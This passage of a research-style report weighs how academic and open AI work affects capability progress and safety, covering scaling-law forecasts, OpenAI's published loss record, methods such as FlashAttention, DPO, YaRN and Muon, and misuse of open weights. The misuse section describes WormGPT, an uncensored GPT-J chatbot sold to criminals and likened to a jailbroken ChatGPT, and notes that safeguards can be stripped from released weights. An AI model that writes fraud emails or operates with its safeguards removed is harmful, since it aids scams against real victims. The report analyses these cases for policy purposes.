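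Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.5^5, or 3%. At 80% per token the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

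The Stanford team tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models, which they could use through OpenAI's interface. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the weaker models did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergent abilities in a large public collection of tests relied on just two all-or-nothing measures.

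Wei replied that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. The same applies to many of the abilities that worry safety researchers. For example, an attacker who gets nine steps of a cyberattack right and fails at the tenth has not broken in. The Stanford result therefore doesn't show that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually in practice. It does suggest that researchers should measure something that improves earlier, such as the probability a model gives to each correct step.

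Later work found jumps that remained even with smooth measures. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI reported in 2024 that performance on some tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how a model divides its probability among the particular wrong answers offered, which is harder to predict than the probability of the right answer.

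Researchers can forecast some sudden jumps in ability before they happen. Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models further on a task and found that the jump then appeared in weaker models. In the best cases, this let them predict the ability of models trained with four times as much computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' warning.

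### Marin's forecasts

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 as much computation. But outsiders learned of the forecast only after it had succeeded, and could not know whether other forecasts had failed.

Marin publishes its forecasts before it has the results. Its Delphi suite, which FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes as modelled on Pythia, is a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss at 300 times the computation.

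Forecasts look more accurate than they are when their errors are expressed as percentages of loss, because no model can remove most of the loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, more model size and data could remove only 0.157 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974. At that point, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the training compute by about 15%, which is still very good, but a 1% error is equivalent to misjudging it by a factor of about two.

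Marin's next two forecasts were in the second range. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the model achieved a lower loss. Dial reports that this run and the later Snowball run both finished within 1% of their targets. These forecasts were harder in one respect because the team had changed the network's design since Delphi.

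Before training the 535-billion-parameter model, the team trained four small models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. The small models used about 1% of the computation planned for the full run, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site. They also exposed a fault in a training signal, which the team fixed before the launch. The team forecast the large model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well models predict many kinds of text.

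About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions. That was in September, two months before pretraining ended, so it doesn't show how the final score compares with the forecast. Even a good score would be hard to interpret. Open Athena announced at the start that the team would keep improving the model during training and that the forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance, and the team did change the mix of training data along the way. If the model beats the forecast, it may be because the scaling law underestimated performance or because the changes helped, so the Delphi result is a cleaner test.

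### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders have much less evidence for checking a frontier company's progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

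Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This matters for a limit based on loss, because going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

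It is much harder to say why the loss began to fall faster. AI may have started to speed up AI research. But gw (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should first have considered the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration comes from OpenAI catching up and may not last.

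The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, although the blog's author doubts it. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. An uncorrected change could hide real progress around 2024, which would make the later fall look more sudden.

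Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. That would help separate these explanations by showing how much of the improvement came from extra computation and how much from better methods. Outsiders can't make this graph because OpenAI has not published the computation used for each model, and they can't remeasure the losses without the base models and the private code. Anyone with enough chips can download Marin's checkpoints and do both.

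METR is still trying to explain why the trend in loss broke while two broader measures of capability stayed on trend. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR hypothesized in a research note published on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

OpenAI's decision led to more openness. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. But both companies decided what to measure and when to publish, and either could stop. An academic model can give outsiders practice with the measurements and a better idea of which data to ask for, but it can't replace the companies' records because it can't show whether progress inside OpenAI is accelerating.

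### Predicting loss and predicting danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives the right token rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. That is about a tenth of Delphi's 0.2% error, so the model could go from useless to expert at this skill without any visible change in the curve. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about real models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models and tracked the gaps between different kinds of text, because smooth average trends can hide large differences.

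Loss also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he counts its failure to capture later training as a drawback for setting limits. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

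In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on pretraining loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if the limit led companies to concentrate on post-training. The analysis didn't need the models' training data, but it was possible only because outsiders could run the open-weight models and measure their loss directly.

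Academic work has begun to connect loss to abilities. The Delphi suite includes forecasts for tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The team first predicts a smooth quantity and then estimates the test score from it. Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* warns that below about 10^21 FLOP the all-or-nothing scores stay near chance even as the underlying probabilities improve, as one would expect from the Stanford team's argument. Similar forecasts for tests of hacking or hazardous biology would be much more useful for safety than a more precise forecast of loss. But the Delphi models have had no post-training, so results from them can't show how well a model would carry out a long task as an agent.

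### Who else can use an accurate formula

The Delphi suite includes a recipe for choosing a model's size and settings for a given computing budget, and developers with no interest in safety can use it too. A developer can also use a scaling law to tell whether a new method is better or just used more computation. Marin did this with its 129-billion-parameter model, which Hall says was 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory and 3.6 times in practice.

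Companies use scaling laws in the same way. The start-up Magic, which wants to automate AI research, cites DeepMind's Chinchilla study as the source of the formula it fitted to its own models. Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 1/50 of the computation. But because the formula came from DeepMind and Magic did the fitting itself, this is an example of open publication, rather than a university, helping a developer.

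How much a public scaling law harms safety depends on what developers would have done without it. Marin's four small models used about 1% as much computation as its final run, so a company that can afford a huge run can easily afford to fit its own curve. It would probably have to anyway, because the constants change with the data and network design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason for companies to run their own tests. Many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, so measurements at university scale may be misleading at the frontier. A small developer gains more from the public law because it may lack the staff and chips to run a good series of experiments.

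Checking a forecast takes much less information than copying a model. Outsiders need the dated forecast, the test and the finished weights, but not the learning rate formula or the details of the data mix, which are more useful to competitors. Marin publishes all of these so that others can build on its work, so any help the recipe gives other developers is mostly a drawback of that aim rather than of making its forecasts checkable.

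## Methods and people that pass from universities to AI companies

A published scaling law helps a developer decide how to spend a computing budget. A published training method can make the same budget go further, so critics of open academic work worry more about methods. Their argument has three premises:

1. Academics discover methods that produce a more capable model for the same cost.
2. Publication gives these methods to every developer, including careless ones.
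3. Developers would not have had them as soon without the academics.

If all three premises are true, universities bring dangerous capabilities closer even when their own models are harmless. In the expression (1 − q) × s − (1 − p) × c, the first premise makes c positive, the second means c must be summed over many developers, and the third keeps p well below 1. The third premise is the hardest to establish, and the histories of four well-known methods show why.

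### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on other tokens. It computes a score for every pair of tokens, so an input of 8,000 tokens can need 64 million scores, and a large model repeats this calculation thousands of times. AI chips have a large, slow memory and a tiny, fast one. Older programs wrote the whole table of scores to the slow memory, read it back for the next calculation and wrote it again, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for data.

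Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention in May 2022. Their program cuts the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory, finishes each block there, and keeps only the running totals it needs to combine them. When training needs the scores again, the program recomputes them because that is quicker than fetching them. The results are the same as before, apart from rounding.

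Dao's team trained GPT-2 models about three times as fast as with Hugging Face's software, but only 1.7 times as fast as with Nvidia's, which was better optimised. The speedup for a whole training run also depends on the share of time spent on attention. If attention takes 20% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the run still takes 87% as long as before.

Meta used part of FlashAttention in its first Llama models in 2023. Closed companies rarely describe their software, but engineers from Nvidia and Meta helped Dao write the third version in 2024. Google researchers had already published half of the idea in December 2021, in a program that also computed attention in pieces and saved a lot of memory but no time. A company would probably have soon found the rest, though none published it in the five months before Stanford did.

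### Direct preference optimisation

Developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve early chat models' answers. People compared pairs of answers, and the developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The chat model then wrote new answers, and training pushed it towards those the reward model scored highly. This process is complicated and often unstable.

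In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could skip the reward model. The usual goal is to earn high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. For that goal, they proved that the reward for an answer can be written in terms of how much more likely the best possible model is to give it than the starting model is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

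−log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π(good) is the probability the model now gives to the preferred answer, and π₀(good) is the probability the starting model gave it. β controls how strongly training discourages change from the starting model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one.

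The Stanford team tested DPO on models of up to about 6 billion parameters. On one summarising task, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 after finding that it needed less computation than reinforcement learning and gave better results. Ai2 used it for the stage of Olmo 3's post-training that compares better and worse answers.

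But post-training then took up a tiny part of the computing time needed to train a large model. DeepSeek reported that it used about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, so eliminating it would have saved only 0.2%. DPO's main benefit was to let groups without a reinforcement learning team train models on preferences. In the same month that Rafailov's team published DPO, Google researchers published another way to do this without reinforcement learning. DPO also did not replace reinforcement learning in the frontier reasoning models that came later.

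### YaRN

Many language models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers by angles that depend on the position. Fast-turning pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow-turning ones track long distances. Training on inputs of 4,000 tokens doesn't cover some of the angles that occur at token 10,000, so the model's predictions become very inaccurate. An earlier remedy scaled all the positions down to fit the range used in training, but this also made neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish.

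YaRN compresses the slow pairs, leaves the fast ones alone and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also adjusts how sharply attention focuses, and the model is then trained a little further. Bowen Peng and colleagues published the method in August 2023. They came from the start-up Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, so YaRN is only partly academic. They reported that it needed 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods.

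DeepSeek used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V3 to 128,000 tokens. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial guide to the company's next large model, says YaRN helps that model handle inputs of up to a million tokens. OpenAI also used YaRN in its open-weight GPT-OSS models. This is a rare public case of a frontier company using a method from a partly non-profit team.

The saving was again small compared with the whole project. Extending DeepSeek-V3's input length took about 119,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total. If the extension had needed 2.5 times as many steps of the same size, the full training would have taken about 6% more chip-hours. A month after YaRN, Meta published a different way to handle long inputs, which slows the rotations, so developers would not have waited long for an alternative.

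### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change each parameter after a training step. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats all the changes to one layer as a matrix, which can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of the change in each direction. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes the strengths equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all end up near 1. This may help the model learn patterns that are important but rare. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a short formula five times to get close enough.

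Keller Jordan and other volunteers developed Muon outside any university project in 2024, during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest used code by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). But two MIT researchers had recommended the type of formula that Muon uses, and scientists at the Flatiron Institute and New York University later worked out better coefficients for it.

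Earlier researchers had published the central idea, but hardly anyone took it up. David Carlson and colleagues equalised the directions of updates in 2015, and another group tried it on modern networks in 2022 but found that a well-tuned older optimiser did better. To spread, the idea also needed a fast implementation and a contest that made the benefit hard to dispute.

Muon set its first language-model record in October 2024, and by February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had adapted it for larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, until the researchers added weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero. Muon then needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot used a variant to train Kimi K2 later that year. PyTorch lists the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and GLM-5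 among Muon's users, and NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Other researchers found smaller savings. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten rivals before comparing them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best rivals, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The team also doubled the speed of a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model just by changing the learning rate. Many reported twofold gains over AdamW came from comparisons with badly tuned versions of it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW.

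Even these gains may not carry over to a finished product. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW was ahead on language models for equal training time, because running Muon itself took up over half of that time. This overhead should matter much less in large runs, where each step processes far more text. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon, 2026) could matter more to companies. It found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point at fewer tokens per parameter. Companies train on a lot of data and then do extensive post-training, so Muon's lower pretraining loss may overstate its value to them.

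MuonH, an improved version of Muon, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that MuonH was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. It also reports that the gap widened in longer runs. Dial says Marin used MuonH for most of its 535-billion-parameter model, so any developer can now read the settings for a large run.

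### What a saving is worth in months

If a method cuts the computation for a given result by a factor of k, and developers increase their training computation by a factor of g each year, the method is worth

12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

of that growth. Epoch AI estimates that g is about 5. A method that halves the cost then buys 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an older estimate of 4.1, which would make it 5.9 months.

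| Reported gain | Factor | Months at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Muon over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters (Wen and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| MuonH over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Muon over AdamW (Liu and colleagues) | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe over its older one, in practice | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| The same, in theory | 6.7 | 14.2 |

So the estimates of what Muon is worth range from three weeks to five months, mostly depending on how well the researchers tuned AdamW.

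These figures also assume that the developer would have had no substitute for the method. If there was an 80% chance that it would have found an equally good one in time, the expected gain from halving the computation needed is about one month. Developers' other methods are improving too. One common estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computation, this makes effective computation grow fifteenfold a year, so halving the computation needed gains only about three months, even if the developer had no substitute.

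### Marin's speedup

Marin's two figures in the table compare its 129-billion-parameter model with the older Delphi recipe. Hall reports that the team achieved the lower figure on Google's chips. A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between chips and is harder to run efficiently, so the theoretical saving can be much larger than the saving in chip time.

The Delphi models are dense, so every token passes through all the parameters. Google had published very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and DeepSeek was using the design by early 2024. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain from mixture-of-experts to be about twofold. If that applies to Marin, all the other changes together account for about 3.3 of the factor of 6.7, and some of those were also already public.

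The 9.6 months in the table therefore measure how far Marin moved ahead of its own earlier recipe. A group that still trained dense models could gain almost all of that from reading about the new recipe, but a company that already trained good mixture-of-experts models would gain much less, and perhaps nothing.

Some private recipes are well ahead of the public ones. Magic says its undisclosed recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models, a lead of about 17 months by the same formula. The recipe combines dozens of changes to the network, optimiser, training objective and data. Magic tests each change by training three models over a hundredfold range of computation, and it found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones. Magic also estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark were 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2,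 respectively. If a small start-up can make this much progress without publishing, the largest companies have probably found many useful methods too, and METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss record is consistent with that.

### How many frontier methods come from universities

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, studied the pretraining methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in one or both models and estimates how much computation the original researchers needed for each method.

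Many of these methods took little compute to develop. Nine needed almost none, and about half could have been developed with no more than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. FlashAttention took about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP on the equivalent of eight A100 chips, or roughly 1/800,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. So a university has enough compute to find a method that frontier developers want, but so do hundreds of other groups, which raises p, the chance that somebody else would have found it.

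Among methods that needed any computation, the amount used in experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, more than three times as many as Princeton ordered in 2024. Barnett counts only the experiments in the original papers, so failed attempts and later tests on large models make the true totals higher.

Barnett classifies seven of the 36 methods, or 19%, as academic. They include AdamW, FlashAttention and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens. Academics produced four of the 15 methods from before 2022 and three of the 21 since then. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but a decline would fit the widening gap in computing power.

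The list covers only pretraining, so it leaves out DPO. It also leaves out YaRN, which DeepSeek used, and whatever methods closed companies use. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced five of the 17 methods listed for its model. Another survey, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), can't provide a comparison because its main list of 26 language-model innovations excludes those that came only from academics. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that company teams get more citations and produce more state-of-the-art models than academic teams, but it doesn't measure which methods developers later used.

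A count of methods also gives a small adjustment to a network the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much each change contributed to efficiency. They trained small models with and without particular features and extrapolated the results to the computation available in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the older LSTM networks. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla advice on model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and these two changes, both from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, made up 88% of the total.

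Academic work still contributed to the largest gains. The transformer depends on attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in 2014, mainly at the University of Montreal. Barnett's method misses this kind of contribution because it credits each advance only to the paper that introduced it. The MIT estimates also rely on a very large extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Still, the evidence suggests that universities supply a minority of the methods in large models, and that companies found the two that mattered most in recent years.

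### Leaders and followers

A published method helps frontier companies least when they already have a private equivalent, but it can help developers behind them a great deal. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the chip-hours (2.8 million compared with 30.8 million). However, Barnett classes only three of DeepSeek-V3's 17 listed methods as academic, so this result is much weaker evidence about universities than about what efficient methods can do.

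A public method can also help large developers more than small ones if its advantage grows with scale. In the MIT experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a moderate loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress helped developers with the most computation more than it helped small ones. Muon seems to favor small developers instead, at least in the tests by Wen and colleagues, where its advantage shrank as models grew.

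The third premise is therefore weakest for frontier companies, which have the chips to test hundreds of ideas and often keep the best ones private. It is stronger for developers who could use FlashAttention but could not have written it. For them p is low because they would have depended on someone else to publish a similar method. Whether that is good or bad for safety depends on who they are. They include careless developers as well as academics and non-profits who do safety research on small budgets.

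### Safety research that improves capabilities

Some methods that made models more capable came from safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

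Some safety researchers think this work made ChatGPT arrive sooner and drew billions of dollars into AI. Others reply that ChatGPT caused so much excitement because OpenAI offered it free to everyone, and that Anthropic had already trained a similar assistant without the publicity. InstructGPT was company research, but DPO later made the same kind of training simpler for everyone. This kind of training is a clear case of capability spillover, because a model that follows instructions is both easier to control and much more useful.

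A smaller example comes from interpretability. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mr". Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, used a simple version of this task to find out why state space models performed worse than transformers. State space models keep a compact running memory of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens.

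The Stanford team found that existing state space models were bad at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them, so it designed a new layer, H3, to do both. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. H3 influenced Mamba, a later design that Nvidia combines with attention in its recent Nemotron models.

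In this case a company's safety research helped university capability research, and the results later reached another company. It is unclear how much interpretability research contributed to H3. The team also used a second memory test from another source, and Stanford researchers had been improving state space models before Anthropic published its work. The interpretability research probably helped the team diagnose the models' weakness sooner, but somebody might well have found it anyway.

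Spillover can also make safety progress look larger than it is. Richard Ren and colleagues studied this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models ordinary ability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

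Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. A developer could raise its score mainly by building a more capable model and then present this as progress in safety. Some measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy were much less correlated with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models know more dangerous things.

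These correlations show that scores on some safety tests tend to improve anyway as models get better, though not that work on truthfulness causes general capability to rise. For such a test, q is close to 1, so a university that raises the score adds little to safety, even if it adds nothing to capability. Academics can have a larger effect by working on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

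### Researchers who join companies

People know things that papers leave out. Someone who has helped train a large model knows which warning signs matter, how to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps, and which published tricks aren't worth trying. Teams that develop models openly write down more of this than most, but a company may still learn it faster by hiring someone who worked on the project.

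Most people with new PhDs in AI go to companies. In 2011, they were equally likely to choose industry or academia, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry, according to Klyman and colleagues. They report that average pay was $113,000 for a computer science professor in the United States and $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. Companies also offer more chips. Academics who have access to any typically have between one and eight, while company researchers may have thousands.

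People who develop well-known methods also move to AI companies. Jordan joined OpenAI after developing Muon, although not from a university, and several of the researchers who built Ai2's Olmo models went to Microsoft. Others work in both academia and industry. Dao, for example, became a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of the company Together AI. People with two such jobs can bring methods from academic research into industry with little difficulty.

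A university project that trains ten students on large models may add fewer than ten experts to the industry. Some would have joined a company anyway and learned the same skills there within months, on much bigger models. The project adds more when it trains people who would otherwise have left the field, or when experienced people are so scarce that companies can't train new staff quickly. Klyman and colleagues' figures show where graduates went, but not what they would have done without their academic projects.

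The effect on safety also depends on which jobs these students take. Learning to train models can make them better at safety research, because they can retrain a model from scratch without part of its training data. Most of the core EleutherAI members who changed jobs because of the project went into alignment, but they were few and already cared about the subject, so their choices are a poor guide to what graduates of an ordinary machine learning laboratory would do. The 70% figure doesn't help either, because it counts people who join a company's safety team together with those who join its pretraining team.

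## Misuse of openly released models

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished model, without the chips, data and skill they would need to train a capable one from a published method. Marin's largest run used an estimated $6 million of chip time. One long attempt at a simulated cyberattack with a DeepSeek model cost about $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

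### Why nobody can take back a release

A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights, because people can run copies on private machines and remove the safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hosting site can stop new downloads of the weights but can't revoke the copies people already have. Published papers are permanent too, but a published method helps only those criminals who can afford to use it.

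Licences don't solve the problem of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. BLOOM's licence also prohibits certain uses without being able to prevent them.

Open weights are in one respect less worrying than open methods. Scott Alexander says in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it. In 2016, before it was clear how much computation frontier models would need, he feared that leaked algorithms might let anyone become a frontier laboratory. Fully open projects publish both their weights and their methods, but anyone who wants to use those methods to build a better model still needs the chips.

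### WormGPT and GPT-4chan

People used EleutherAI's GPT-J for two notorious projects. One was WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum in 2023 as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. Warminsky reports in *By criminals, for criminals* that the email security company SlashNext identified the underlying model as a customised GPT-J. SlashNext used WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive".

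The developer told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch and had roughly 200 paying customers. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000, so total sales were probably between €100,000 and €1 million. These sales are evidence of demand, but neither report identifies a victim. The developer also said that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, but this claim isn't reliable because he was by then trying to present the product as harmless.

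The developer of WormGPT could probably have built much the same service on a model other than GPT-J. After the original shut down, TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* described successors that used models from xAI and Mistral. Meta's first Llama models had also leaked online before SlashNext published its findings.

For the other project, GPT-4chan, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J in 2022 on more than three years of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. He then had the model write over 30,000 posts on the forum without saying that they came from a bot. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the company cut off access, as Fortune (2022) reported.

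In *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*, Liang and Reich (2022) called this a deception that undermined responsible AI science. By 5 July, 360 people had signed their statement, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to detect it. They objected to what Kilcher did with the model, not to EleutherAI's release of GPT-J. Percy Liang started Marin two years later.

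Kilcher asked critics for a concrete instance of harm and complained that he got none. Thousands of hateful posts are a harm of some kind, but 4chan already had plenty, and it is hard to say how much worse his bot made the forum.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, Liang and other Stanford researchers turned the smallest of Meta's first Llama models into a chat assistant called Alpaca. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and trained the Llama model on them. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

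Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online and took it down about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. But the team had published the training examples and code, and the Llama weights had leaked earlier that month, so other people rebuilt similar assistants within days, some on a single home graphics card.

There is no well-known case of serious harm from Alpaca. Its main effect was to show how cheaply people could train an open model to imitate some of a closed model's behaviour. The method remained public after Stanford withdrew the demo, and developers have since used it on far better models.

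### Stable Diffusion and the LAION dataset

The harm from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, is much better documented. Björn Ommer's research group at LMU Munich and a researcher at the company Runway designed the generator. Stability AI paid for most of the computation.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Earlier models usually removed noise from every pixel. The Munich group first compressed the picture and then removed noise from the compressed version. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, while Stable Diffusion's compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This reduced the computation enough for the model to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

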